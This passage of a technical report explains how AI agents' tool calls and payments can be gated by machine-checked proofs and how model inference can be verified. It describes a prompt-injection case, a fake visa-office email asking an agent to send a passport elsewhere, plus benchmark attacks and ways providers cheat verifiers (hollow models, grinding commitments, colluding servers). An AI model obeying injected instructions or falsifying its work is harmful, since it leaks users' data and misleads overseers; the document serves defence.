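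Hotel Aurora gets an 8, and the agent asks to book it for 900 EUR. If the hotel refuses, nothing changes and the clauses still hold. If it accepts, the new state satisfies them too:

> spent = 0 + 900 = 900 ≤ 2,000
>
> rating(Aurora) = 8 ≥ 7
>
> the passport's recipients have not changed

The proof is one line of Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (software for writing and checking formal proofs). It splits the claim into cases and calculates each one. After the checker accepts the proof, the Airlock makes the booking.

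Next the agent reads an e-mail that claims to be from the visa office and asks for the passport to be sent to x@visa.io. The agent tries to send it, but the Airlock rejects the call because that address isn't the consulate's. This check doesn't depend on recognising the e-mail as an attack or working out why the agent made the request. The agent also can't copy the passport into another message, because it never receives the passport's contents.

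The budget clause limits the total, not each booking. Suppose the second night costs 500 EUR, bringing the total to 1,400 EUR. A third night at 700 EUR would raise it to 2,100 EUR, so the agent couldn't prove that the total stays within budget. If the third night cost 500 EUR instead, the total would be 1,900 EUR and the booking could go ahead.

To collect the escrow, the agent calls a tool named `settle`. Ciliberto and colleagues build it from an unrestricted payment tool by adding the contract's goal as a precondition:

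> Goal(s): s contains a booking for each of nights 1, 2 and 3, and visa = granted
>
> D_settle(s, s′) holds if and only if Goal(s) and D_pay(s, s′)

While the visa is pending, the goal is false and the model of `settle` has no outcomes, so condition (1) fails. Before the contract starts, someone must also prove that paying out the escrow never breaks a clause when the goal holds. With that done, the obligation reduces to the goal itself:

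> Obl_settle(v) holds if and only if Goal(s) holds for every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s)

Once the agent can see three bookings and a granted visa, another one-line proof releases the 300 EUR. The family doesn't have to approve the payment and can't block it. This is better for the agency than ERC-8183, which refunds the client if the evaluator doesn't respond. But the agency takes on another risk, because the family gets the 300 EUR back if the visa is refused, even if the agency has already booked all three nights.

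### Keeping a proof valid while the world changes

It takes time to write and check a proof, and prices, balances and deadlines can change meanwhile. The Airlock therefore keeps working while it waits for the agent:

1. It checks the evidence for the contract's assumptions and runs the control step once. The travel contract starts only if the escrow is in place, the clauses hold and enough time remains.
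2. It publishes a numbered view of the current state.
3. The agent can submit a request, which contains a tool, an input, the number of the view it used, an allowance n and a proof. The checker examines the proof while the loop continues.
4. If the checker has accepted the proof, and no more than n control steps have passed since that view, the Airlock runs the call once.
5. It runs the control step, which may wait, correct a problem or close the contract. If the contract is still active, the loop returns to step 2.

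The allowance changes what the agent must prove. Under the *delayed obligation*, the call has to satisfy conditions (1) and (2) in every active state that up to n control steps could produce:

> Obl_T^≤n(i, v) holds if and only if conditions (1) and (2) hold with u as the starting state for all active states s and u such that View(s) = v, C(s) holds, and u can be reached from s in at most n control steps.

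With n = 0 this is the ordinary obligation. A larger n gives the agent more time but makes the claim harder to prove.

Ciliberto and colleagues describe a budget for cloud computing that shows the trade-off, here with invented numbers. The budget is 100 EUR, the running jobs cost up to 2 EUR a minute, and shutting them down takes up to three minutes. The clause has to keep 6 EUR in reserve for the shutdown, so it requires bill + 6 ≤ 100. The latest view shows a bill of 60 EUR, and the agent wants to buy a dataset for 25 EUR. If each control step lasts a minute and the purchase is instant, the agent must prove:

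> 60 + 2n + 25 + 6 ≤ 100

This holds for n = 4, where the left side is 99, but not for n = 5, where it is 101. So the agent has four control steps to find the proof and get it checked. If the agent takes six minutes, it must start again from a newer view. By then the bill may be 72 EUR, in which case the purchase no longer fits the budget.

A request also becomes invalid if the agent has made another call after the view that the request relies on. Otherwise the agent could use the same view to prepare two bookings of 1,100 EUR, each within the budget on its own, and run both.

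### The compliance and completion theorems

The guarantees rest on four assumptions. The failures in the last column are invented.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|---|
| A1: sound checking | If the checker accepts a proof, the claim is true | A bug lets through a proof that 5 ≥ 7 |
| A2: coverage | For every call a model covers, the model includes all states that can really occur | The tool's records show 950 EUR committed after a booking capped at 900 |
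| A3: initialisation and control | The control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and never breaks them later | The contract starts with a hotel rated 5 already booked |
| A4: execution integrity | The Airlock follows its loop, reads the state after each operation, and runs only the call that the proof covers, once and in time | The Airlock checks a proof for Aurora and then books Belvedere |

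The compliance theorem states that, under A1 to A4, the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract through the moment it closes. If the contract never closes, they hold for as long as it runs. They hold whatever requests and proofs the agent submits.

The proof considers one operation at a time. A3 ensures that the contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses. If the next operation is a control step, A3 also ensures that every outcome in the step's model satisfies them. If it is a tool call, A4 means that the checker accepted a proof for exactly this call, and A1 means that the obligation is true. The allowance ensures that the obligation covers the state in which the call actually starts. In both cases, A2 ensures that the model's outcomes include whatever actually happens. The clauses therefore hold throughout the operation, and the next operation starts from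 a state that satisfies them.

"At every instant" includes the middle of a call. A simpler budget check might read the total before each call and refuse new calls once the money has run out, but a single call could still overspend.

The completion theorem covers contracts built like the travel contract. Under the same assumptions, such a contract ends in at most one of these ways:

- It is *void*, which means that the conditions for starting didn't hold and the agent made no calls.
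- It is *settled*, which means that the agreed payment procedure ran from a state where the goal held.
- It is *terminated*, which means that the agreed closing procedure, here a refund, ran after the control step found a reason to stop.

The agency therefore can't collect the escrow on a contract that has already ended in a refund. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach the goal or that a bank will complete the transfer. If the contract has a deadline, a further result shows that the payment or refund procedure begins by then.

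None of the four assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent. But A2 would fail if the agent could alter the records by some other route, so the Airlock has to isolate the agent. The theorems also concern only what the records contain, so the family needs separate grounds for believing that the records match the world and that the clauses express what the family wants.

A1 is probably the easiest of the four to support. Lean checks every proof with a small core program called its kernel, and slides from Lean (2026) list several independent versions of the kernel in different programming languages. When two versions disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug. An Airlock could require several versions to accept the same claim, so a false proof would get through only if all of them wrongly accepted it. A2 is harder to support because somebody has to know everything a hotel's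 booking system might do.

### When a fixed rule would be enough

Most current safeguards of this kind are *policy engines*, which decide whether a call may run and don't require the agent to prove anything. Ciliberto and colleagues discuss two examples. CaMeL separates the agent's planning from untrusted data and restricts what each tool may do with that data. FORGE applies logical rules to the history of the agent's actions.

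A fixed rule can be stricter than necessary. For the travel budget, a cap of 600 EUR per night is safe because three nights then cost at most 1,800 EUR. But it would forbid a first night at 900 EUR followed by two at 500 EUR, which total only 1,900 EUR. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the obligation is the most permissive safe test given the same models, view and allowance, meaning that any other safe rule accepts only calls whose obligations are true. If no program can decide all of a contract's obligations, every safe automatic rule must reject some harmless calls.

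This advantage is smaller in practice than it sounds. A better rule for the travel budget is to add the new price to the running total and compare the result with 2,000. That rule accepts the 900 EUR night, needs no proof from the agent and takes one line of ordinary code. The other travel clauses and the cloud budget are just as easy to check. For contracts like these, the main benefit of the formal approach is that the Airlock derives the test from the clauses and models, so nobody has to write it by hand and risk getting it wrong.

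Proofs supplied by the agent become more useful when a claim covers too many cases to check individually. The Lean slides include a theorem that, for one compression program, compressing and then decompressing any data within a size limit returns the original exactly. A company could require a proof like this before letting an agent install a new version of its backup software, because tests couldn't cover every possible file and no simple rule could determine from the code whether the program always restores the original. The Airlock would still block a correct program if the agent couldn't find the proof.

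### Designs that don't ask the agent for a proof

Several other projects from 2026 use formal methods or strict checks on single calls but keep the agent's part simpler. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the agent makes ordinary tool calls and never writes Lean. The host computer intercepts each call, reads the current data from its own systems and works out the facts the policy needs. The host looks for a customer's approval of a refund in its own records, so a claim of approval in an e-mail has no effect. A user's confirmation applies to one exact proposal and works only once. The host also records each approved call before running it, so that an agent can't repeat a single-use payment after the first attempt times out.

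*Agenra* (2026) describes an authorisation program with a core verified in Lean. The paper's list of what the proofs don't cover includes the tool descriptions, the software that runs the core, and any hidden effects of a call. The surrounding software must also block any call the core rejects. If it logs the error and runs the call anyway, the rejection has no effect.

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, gives each action a precondition, which must hold before it, and a postcondition, which must hold after it. Lean checks both and links the steps into a certificate for the whole sequence. Koomullil, of the company Ascendr, tested this on file operations in a sandbox. The method blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions, short of the 95% target, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden text patterns and none without any check. It didn't block any legitimate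 deletions or similar operations. The log of the unsafe actions that got through pointed to conditions missing from the rules, so a better proof checker wouldn't have stopped them.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, use no formal proofs at all. The agent fills in a form stating what a call is for, which data it affects and how risky it is. A server compares these statements with its own records and then allows the call, denies it or sends it to a person for review. The form can never give the agent more authority than it already had. For limits such as the number of records in an export, the server checks:

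> amount in the call ≤ amount the agent declared ≤ amount the user's request permits

If the user permits 100 records and the agent declares 50, a call for 40 passes this check. The server denies a call for 80 because it contradicts the declaration, even though 80 is below the user's limit.

Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, and the server made the specified decision in all of them, which mainly shows that it follows its own rules. When commercially hosted models filled in the forms, the results matched the test program's in only 156 of 224 attempts. The part of the system connected to a real application could create drafts but not carry out actions.

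*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive tests with live agents. Its program traces whether untrusted text or secret data could influence a call, and separately checks whether the user's request authorised the call's effects. On eight security benchmarks with three families of models, the program had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14. The agents' scores on ordinary tasks fell by at most three points.

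However, Li and colleagues tested a different version from the one their theorems cover. The certified version must keep every block that separates the call from a dangerous influence, and it rechecks the final call. The tested version can restore a blocked call if the user's request seems to authorise it, and can repair a call without rechecking it. The benchmark scores are good evidence that the tested version resists those attacks, but they don't show how much useful work an agent could do under the certified version.

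### Who writes the contracts, and what proofs cost

Ciliberto and colleagues have less practical evidence than this. They have checked their definitions and theorems in Lean and published the code, but they report no trials with live agents. The travel session is an illustration with simplified proofs. They suggest that a trial measure how often agents finish the task, how long proofs take to find and check, and how many requests expire. It should count completed tasks as well as violations, because an Airlock that rejected every call would allow no violations.

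Someone also has to write the formal material. The family and the agency agree on the clauses, but few families could write or read them in Lean. Ciliberto and colleagues propose AI systems that would draft clauses from ordinary language, explain them and look for unintended outcomes. They haven't built or tested such a system. Common contracts could use templates that experts have reviewed.

Writing the tool models takes more work, and small mistakes in them cause trouble. If a booking model leaves out a possible extra charge, the compliance theorem no longer applies. If it allows for a charge of any size, the agent can't prove that any booking stays within the budget. A model can be both accurate and useful only if the payment service enforces a firm limit on charges. Ciliberto and colleagues want developers to package each service's tools, models and proofs as a reusable module. A payment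 module could then support many contracts with different budgets, though its developer would need to review it whenever the payment provider changed its rules.

How hard it is to find a proof depends heavily on the claim. For the travel contract, Lean's automation can handle the arithmetic and the short lists of cases. Harder claims might need a specialised AI prover, which can be separate from the agent because the checker works the same way whoever found the proof. No method can settle every claim that Lean can express, so some searches will fail however much computing the agent's operator pays for. Nobody has yet published figures for the time or money needed to find proofs in a working proof-carrying contract.

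Koomullil intends certificates for uses where a mistake costs roughly ten times as much as the check, such as medical advice or irreversible actions. By that standard, sending a passport to a stranger is worth checking, but a web request that costs 0.02 USDC probably isn't.

The agent's side loses money if the search for a proof fails. If the agency's agent has made the bookings and obtained the visa but can't produce an acceptable proof within 30 days, the family keeps the trip and gets its 300 EUR back. The proof is easy for this contract, but a provider that is offered a contract with a more difficult goal should try to prove a sample case before signing.

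## Proving that a computation was carried out

The proofs in the travel contract concerned what a booking or a payment would do. The client in the invoice job wants to know whether the agent ran the promised model on all 10,000 scans, or ran it on 2,000 and guessed the rest. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a given program, run on a given input, produced a given output, and a gate can make payment depend on that proof. People first did this with much smaller programs than a language model.

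### Buying a secret with a proof

In 2016 Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, used a *zero-knowledge contingent payment* to buy the solution to a sudoku. The seller encrypts the solution with a key k. The buyer receives the encrypted file, the hash of k and a zero-knowledge proof of this claim:

> decrypting this file with the key behind this hash gives a valid solution to this sudoku

The buyer then locks money in a transaction that pays the seller for publishing a value with that hash before a deadline. The seller can collect only by publishing k, which the buyer reads from the blockchain and uses to decrypt the file. This ties the payment to the handover, which a zero-knowledge proof alone can't do. The blockchain only has to check one hash, and the buyer's own computer checks the proof.

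Campanelli, Gennaro, Goldfeder and Nizzardo found a flaw in this scheme in 2017. The proof system needs public parameters, and whoever generates them can plant a weakness. A dishonest seller could use that weakness to forge proofs, so the buyer generated the parameters. But a dishonest buyer could choose parameters that made the proof leak part of the solution, and then never pay. The seller therefore has to check the parameters before using them. They also pointed out that the scheme fails when the buyer is paying for the proof itself. If a client agrees to pay a storage company for proof that it still has a file, the client has no reason to pay once the proof arrives.

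FairSwap, which Dziembowski, Eckey and Faust published in 2018, doesn't use a zero-knowledge proof. The seller sends the encrypted file and commits to every intermediate result of the program that checks it. The buyer locks the money, the seller reveals the key, and the buyer decrypts the file and runs the check. If some step is wrong, the buyer sends only that step to a smart contract, which recomputes it and refunds the money. If the buyer doesn't complain in time, the seller gets paid. This is close to Masumi's rule, except that a program settles the complaint instead of three administrators. It costs very little when both sides are honest, but the buyer has to be online to object.

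All of these schemes need a claim that a program can check. A program can check a sudoku solution against exact rules, but there are no such rules for whether a table faithfully transcribes a set of scans. The closest checkable claim is that a particular model produces that table when given those scans.

### ZkInferenceEscrow, step by step

*Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments*, a 2026 post on the forum Ethereum Research, uses a claim of that kind. Its design, ZkInferenceEscrow, gives x402 the check on the paid-for work that it lacks. The provider first turns its model into a *circuit*, a fixed set of equations that hold only if the model ran correctly. Each circuit has a *verifying key*, a small file that a verifier needs to check proofs about that circuit. A job then has six steps:

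1. *Quote.* The client sends a request. The server replies with a price, the verifying key of one circuit and a commitment to the client's input.
2. *Signed authorisation.* The client signs a token transfer that somebody else can submit. The transfer contains a one-time number, calculated from all the details of the request. Anyone who changes the price or the circuit on the way invalidates the signature.
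3. *Delivery.* The provider runs the model and returns the answer over the web, in under a second.
4. *Proof.* The provider meanwhile generates a zero-knowledge proof that this circuit, on the committed input, gives the delivered output.
5. *Settlement.* A single blockchain transaction verifies the proof, pays the provider and publishes the output.
6. *Refund.* If no valid proof arrives by the deadline, the client can take the money back without anyone's permission.

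The verifier V checks the computation itself, so the job doesn't need an evaluator as it does in ERC-8183. The client can't refuse to pay after seeing the answer. The provider carries the remaining risk, because the client has the answer from step 3 onwards. If the provider's proving software crashes, the provider doesn't get paid for its work. A careful provider would wait until the money is in escrow before answering, since a signed transfer is worthless if the client empties the account first.

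Publishing the output also has a drawback, because anyone can read it on the blockchain. That would be unacceptable for a table of suppliers and invoice totals unless it were encrypted, and the post's author has a design for encrypting the output.

The only available measurements are the author's, taken on Base Sepolia, a test network whose tokens have no value. Opening and settling one escrow took about 970,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum-type networks charge for computation. The author cut this by about 84%, to roughly 155,000 gas, by letting the client fund many calls with one deposit (a *channel*) and verifying eight proofs together. With the proofs batched, opening the escrow used more gas than verifying them, so the shared deposit mattered more than further savings on verification.

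A settlement cost about $0.018, so settling the 10,000 invoices one at a time would use about 180 of the 200 USDC. The author expects batching to reduce the cost to fractions of a cent per settlement.

Generating a proof took between 2 and 22 seconds, depending on the model. The author puts the practical limit on ordinary hardware at models in the low tens of millions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A model of that size could sort invoices from delivery notes. Modern language models are larger and need different proof systems.

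### How a short check can cover a huge calculation

Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, and every entry of a matrix product is a sum. The *sumcheck protocol* lets a verifier check an enormous sum without adding it up. A toy case has four terms, given by a function h of two inputs that are each 0 or 1:

> h(0,0) = 3, h(0,1) = 1, h(1,0) = 4, h(1,1) = 2

The prover claims that the terms add up to 10. Both sides extend h to other numbers using straight lines, which here gives h(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y. The protocol then removes one input per round:

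1. The prover sends the line 4 + 2z, the sum of the terms when the first input is z. Its values at 0 and 1 are 4 and 6, which add up to 10 as claimed. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, where the line has the value 14.
2. The prover sends the line 8 − 2z, which is h(5, z). Its values at 0 and 1 are 8 and 6, which add up to 14. The verifier picks another random number, say 3, where the line has the value 2.
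3. The verifier checks that h(5, 3) = 2.

If the prover had claimed 11, it would have had to send a wrong line in the first round. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the wrong line almost certainly gives a wrong value at the random number. The prover then has to justify that value in the next round, and the last step exposes the error. Real systems choose the random number from a set so large that the prover has a negligible chance of escaping detection by luck. A sum of 2^30 terms, about a billion, takes only 30 rounds.

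For the last step, the verifier needs one value that depends on the model's weights (its learned parameters), which the provider may want to keep secret. The provider commits to the weights beforehand, and the commitment lets it prove that the value is correct. Functions that aren't sums, such as the exponentials in a language model, go into a table of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. The prover can also derive the random numbers by hashing its own messages, so no verifier has to be online while it works.

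Producing a proof takes much more work than checking it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives several reasons. GPUs are built for short, imprecise numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic on longer ones. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the model, and the prover must encode and commit to all that data. For one training step on a model with 7 billion parameters, a prover allocated about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which was possible only because it handled one layer at a time.

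### What proving a language model costs now

In 2024, zkLLM showed that proving the computation of a model with 13 billion parameters was possible. Proving one pass over 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) took 803 seconds. Proving a long reply with a new proof for each token would have taken weeks. Several newer systems prove the computation for all the tokens of a reply together.

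The table combines the survey's figures with those of two systems from late 2026. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover for models with around 30 billion parameters. FlashProve is a research prototype from Anthropic and several partners, and its figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The developers measured their own systems, under different conditions.

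| System | Model | Hardware | What one proof covers | Cost of proving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | One pass over a short input | 21.8 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2; Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU servers | Every token of a reply | Up to 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, 86 for Gemma |
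| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 GPU | Output of an integer version of the model | 53 tokens a second |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | A whole reply, with random sampling and the stopping rule | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 GPU | By default, one token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens | About 110 tokens a second |

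The Attestable row deserves the least weight because its figures come from the company's own blog and the company hasn't published its code. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the blog labels the figures alpha results.

FlashProve's result is a large advance, but the headline numbers need some explanation. Llama 4 Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, a model that uses only part of its network for each token, here about 17 billion of 400 billion parameters. The 110 tokens a second include prompt tokens. As Solberg explains, the default proof checks only one new token, the model's top choice after that text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. The prover handles 24 requests at a time, so a full batch at 1,024 tokens per request takes about 24 × 1,024 / 110 = 223 seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for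 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

Proving still takes far more computation than running the model. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as a standard program for serving the same model, and Sable needs 41 to 50 times as much as Solberg's own serving program. The gap used to be much wider. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) measured 147.7 seconds for a zkGPT proof of 64 tokens on a machine that ran the model itself in 0.095 seconds, a factor of about 1,560. They made zkGPT up to 6.84 times faster by splitting the proof into parts that run in parallel, with shared commitments to the values passed between parts.

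At these prices, proofs for the invoice job are almost affordable. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. If the agent first turned each scan into text and used one such request per invoice, the proofs would cost 640 dollars for a job that pays 200, and would take one GPU almost 11 days. Fitting four invoices into each request would cut the cost to about 160 dollars. The operator would do better to prove the work on only 100 invoices that the client picks at random after delivery, which would cost 6.40 dollars.

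Proof size also limits which gates can check a proof. A FlashProve proof is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to verify on 24 processor threads. A Sable proof for a 4,096-token request is 135 MiB. A server can handle either, but both are far too large for a smart contract. The usual remedy is to produce a second, much smaller proof that the first one passed its check. Solberg has built only some of the parts for this.

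### The proof covers an integer copy of the model

A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer. Ordinary language models calculate with rounded decimals, and the order of the additions changes the rounding. That order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input, with no random sampling, gave 80 different outputs. These proof systems therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

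The provider then has to serve that version, or its replies won't match the proofs. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve's developers compared 192 stored replies from an ordinary copy of the model with the integer version's top choices. None matched at every token. An honest provider running the usual software would therefore fail an exact check on almost every long reply.

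The integer version can also be slightly worse. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On two newer Qwen models, scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic fell by less than two percentage points. That is probably acceptable for most work, but the parties should test the integer version on invoices before they write it into a contract.

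### What an accepted proof leaves open

If the agent proves that the agreed model produced this table from the 10,000 scans and the agreed prompt, the agent cannot have skipped 8,000 invoices or invented the suppliers instead of running the model. But the proof would still be valid if the model misread a total or obeyed instructions hidden in a scan, because it shows only which model and inputs produced the table.

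The protection a proof gives also depends on the exact claim it proves. FlashProve doesn't distinguish a reply that the provider cut short from one that the model ended itself, so a table cut off at row 9,000 could come with a valid proof. Sable prevents this by including the rule for when the model stops in its claim. If the model chooses among likely tokens at random and the provider controls the random numbers, the provider can also rerun the model until it likes the result. Sable therefore calculates the random numbers from a value that the client supplies.

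An agent's work usually involves many model calls with tool calls in between. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves the full transcript of an agent's run at once. For a run of a real coding assistant, proving took 99.74 seconds and verification took 0.28 seconds. A proof that the model processed a tool's answer correctly doesn't establish that the answer is true.

### Some weights, the committed weights and the advertised weights

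The name of the model is harder to prove than the calculation. In what follows, A is the model's architecture (the layout of its layers), x the input, y the output and c a published commitment to the weights. A claim about the model could take any of these forms, from weakest to strongest:

The *some weights* claim is that there are weights W with which A turns x into y. The *committed weights* claim adds that W matches the commitment c. The *advertised weights* claim also adds that c is the commitment to the advertised model's weights.

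Proving that an answer came from some set of weights shows almost nothing, because the provider could pick new weights for every answer, including weights that make the model print a table the provider wrote in advance. A commitment forces the provider to use the same weights for every request, but the proof doesn't limit which weights the provider commits to.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows what a dishonest provider can do with that freedom. The provider advertises a large model but fills it with weights that make it behave exactly like a much smaller one, and commits to those weights honestly. The layer sizes and parameter count match the advertisement. To answer a request, the provider runs only the small model. Because the large model would give the same answer, the provider can also produce a valid proof for the large model. The client pays the large model's price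 for answers computed by the small one. Every proof is still true, and Gong and colleagues stress that the proof system remains sound.

The fix is to check c itself. If the weights are public, anyone can download them, convert them by the published procedure, compute the commitment and compare it with c. Sable allows this because its commitment is a plain Merkle root. In *NanoZK*, by Wang (2026), the verifier likewise compares a public Merkle root with the one announced for the model. A hollow model has different weights, so its root is different. Gong and colleagues therefore treat deployments tied to public weights or to a reference model as outside the scope of their attack.

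If the weights are secret, outsiders can't do this comparison. Someone the client trusts could inspect the weights and sign the commitment. Alternatively, an evaluator could test the committed model and ask for a proof with each answer. The scores then apply to the model committed to in c, and any later reply with a valid proof for c comes from that same model. A hollow model would score like a small one. The scores wouldn't reveal its size, but a client who cares about accurate invoices probably cares more about the scores than the size.

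### From the weights to the verifier on the blockchain

ZkInferenceEscrow builds the weights into the circuit, so the verifying key identifies the model. Confirming the model's identity takes two checks, which ZkInferenceEscrow at first treated as one. The first is that the published weights produce the verifying key, and the second is that the verifier on the blockchain was generated from that key.

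Reproducing the key from the weights took 15 to 100 seconds and used 7 to 8 GB of memory. Three independent parties did this and signed their results. Reproducing the verifier from the key took 0.28 seconds and required three small files but no weights. Nobody else had tried this when the author last reported.

For a while, the author's own contract for batched proofs used a verifier generated from an older key than the published one, so it would have checked proofs about a different circuit from the one in the public record. The author noticed the mismatch, replaced the verifier in September 2026 and added a check that blocks outdated keys.

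If a model's weights are secret, outsiders can perform only the less demanding check. It shows that the verifier matches the key, but not which model the key came from.

### Running the model again

When the checker has the weights, it can avoid proofs and run the model itself. The obstacle is the rounding described above, since an honest provider's output will sometimes differ from the checker's. Karvonen and colleagues get round this by making both sides use the same random seed. A language model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and the sampling method adds random noise before it picks the highest total:

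> total(token) = logit(token) + T × noise(token)

T is the temperature, which sets how much randomness to allow. With a shared seed the noise is identical on both sides, so any remaining difference comes from the logits. The checker feeds the provider's whole reply through its own copy of the model and computes, for each position:

> δ = total(checker's choice) − total(provider's token)

When both chose the same token, as they did for over 98% of tokens, δ is 0. Suppose the checker's copy gives its highest total, 12.31, to "7", but the provider wrote "1", which gets 12.30. Then δ is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If "1" got only 8.20, δ would be 4.11, and the provider probably ran something else. The checker averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with what honest providers' machines produce.

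The method can detect a provider that has compressed the weights to 4 bits each to save money. With 300 tokens, it separated such providers from honest ones with an AUC above 0.999. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen cheating sample looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the provider also sends a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values, two tokens are enough for the same score. Smaller changes are harder to detect. In one model, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was difficult to detect when honest providers used different types of GPU, because ordinary differences between the GPUs hid the change.

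A gate passes or fails work at a chosen threshold, so the client needs to know the error rate at that threshold, which an AUC doesn't provide. If the client set the threshold so that 1% of honest samples fail, and treated each invoice as a separate sample, about 100 of an honest agent's 10,000 invoices would be flagged. It makes more sense to judge the job as a whole, and to investigate a bad result before refusing payment.

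Checking a finished reply is often three to five times as fast as writing it, because the model can process all the tokens at once. It also takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for a proof. But the checker needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed, and Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that the customer of a closed model never has these. A smart contract couldn't run the model either, so it would have to accept the checker's signed verdict.

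Without the shared seed, fingerprints show only that the model would have had these internal values given this text. A provider could therefore invent the suppliers, run the model over the invented table and send correct fingerprints.

### Checking multiplications with a secret

A client with a modest computer can also check a server's matrix multiplications one by one. The standard trick is much older than language models. The client picks a secret row of random numbers s, and works out u = sW once for each weight matrix W. When the server later claims that z is the product of W and some vector v, the client checks:

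> s · z = u · v

For a matrix with 5,000 rows and columns, this takes 10,000 multiplications instead of 25 million. A wrong z almost never passes, as long as the server doesn't know s.

*Maverick* (2026), a system that shares its name with the Llama model, similarly delegates matrix-vector products to a server. The server does no work beyond running the model, and the client's memory use peaked at 7 GB for Llama 4. For comparison, *Maverick* reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove a single next token on the same model.

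A company's server could act as the gate by holding the secret s and running such a check, but a public blockchain can't, because everyone, including the provider, can read what it stores.

### Checking a random part of the work

A verifier who can't repeat a whole computation can still check random parts of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider first commits to every intermediate value of a run with a Merkle tree. Only after that, the verifier picks a random output value and recomputes it from the values that feed into it. The verifier then moves to one of those values at random and repeats the check, continuing back through the network to the input.

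Checking isolated values would miss too many wrong models, although it would be simpler than checking a full path. In experiments, a wrong model's values often looked consistent in the early layers and became inconsistent only near the end. A full path always crosses the late layers and also ends at the real input, which the provider can't change.

Proving then takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but the guarantee is weaker. The theory covers a provider that used a substantially different model. For a provider that falsifies individual values, the evidence is only experimental. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, Anchuri and colleagues found that several natural ways of forging the values failed, but someone may still find one that works. The opened values also reveal part of the model.

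Repeating the check helps. If each check catches a certain kind of cheating with probability p, then n independent checks catch it with probability

> 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5%, a hundred checks catch the provider 99.4% of the time. Such checks work well for a provider that handles thousands of requests and has something to lose, but badly for a single job done by an unknown provider.

In a preprint, the independent researcher Song combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs. The design checks random blocks of the ordinary, rounded calculation, so the provider can use its normal software and keep its weights secret. Under the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and always pass, which might be enough to falsify every total in the invoice table. Song chose these settings to catch a provider that routes requests to a cheaper model, and says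 the guarantee doesn't cover small changes to the output.

Tightening the threshold from the default of one half to one tenth raises the number of samples the strongest version needs from 315 to 2,073, and proving then takes about 6.6 times as much computation. So many samples are needed because they are chosen by hashing the provider's own commitment, not by a verifier. A dishonest provider can therefore try new commitments in private until one produces favorable samples, and Song allows for 2^64 attempts. A version that takes its randomness from outside used only 153 samples, but a proof for a model with just 0.6 billion parameters still took 450 seconds of GPU time.

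### Letting two servers argue

A client can also use *refereed delegation*, giving the same job to two servers and investigating only if their answers differ. Anchuri and colleagues include a version for neural networks. Each server commits to the state of its calculation after every step. If the final outputs differ, the referee asks both servers for the state halfway through. If the halfway states agree, the dispute lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The referee keeps halving the disputed section until it reaches a single step where the servers started from the same state and ended in different ones, and then computes that step itself.

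A calculation with a billion steps needs about 30 rounds of this. The referee does so little work that a smart contract can fill the role, and some systems that process Ethereum transactions in bulk already settle disputes this way. When the servers agree, which should be nearly always, the client pays for two ordinary runs and no proof. Based on the factors above, that is many times cheaper than using Sable or FlashProve.

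The method needs at least one honest server. Two servers under the same owner could agree on an invented table, and the referee would never look at it. Both servers must have the weights, which rules out most closed models. They must also get exactly the same result when both are honest, so they need either an integer model or software that fixes the order of every addition. Otherwise a harmless rounding difference could start a dispute, and the referee would name an honest server as the cheat.

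## Relying on signed statements from hardware, servers and data services

A proof of inference can show that the agreed model turned the 10,000 scans into a table, but not that the client received the table, because a delivery isn't the result of a calculation. The same is true of a hotel booking, a visa or a bank transfer. A contract that depends on such a fact needs someone to report it, and the *oracle problem* is that the gate can't check whether the report is true.

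### Why the gate has to take someone's word

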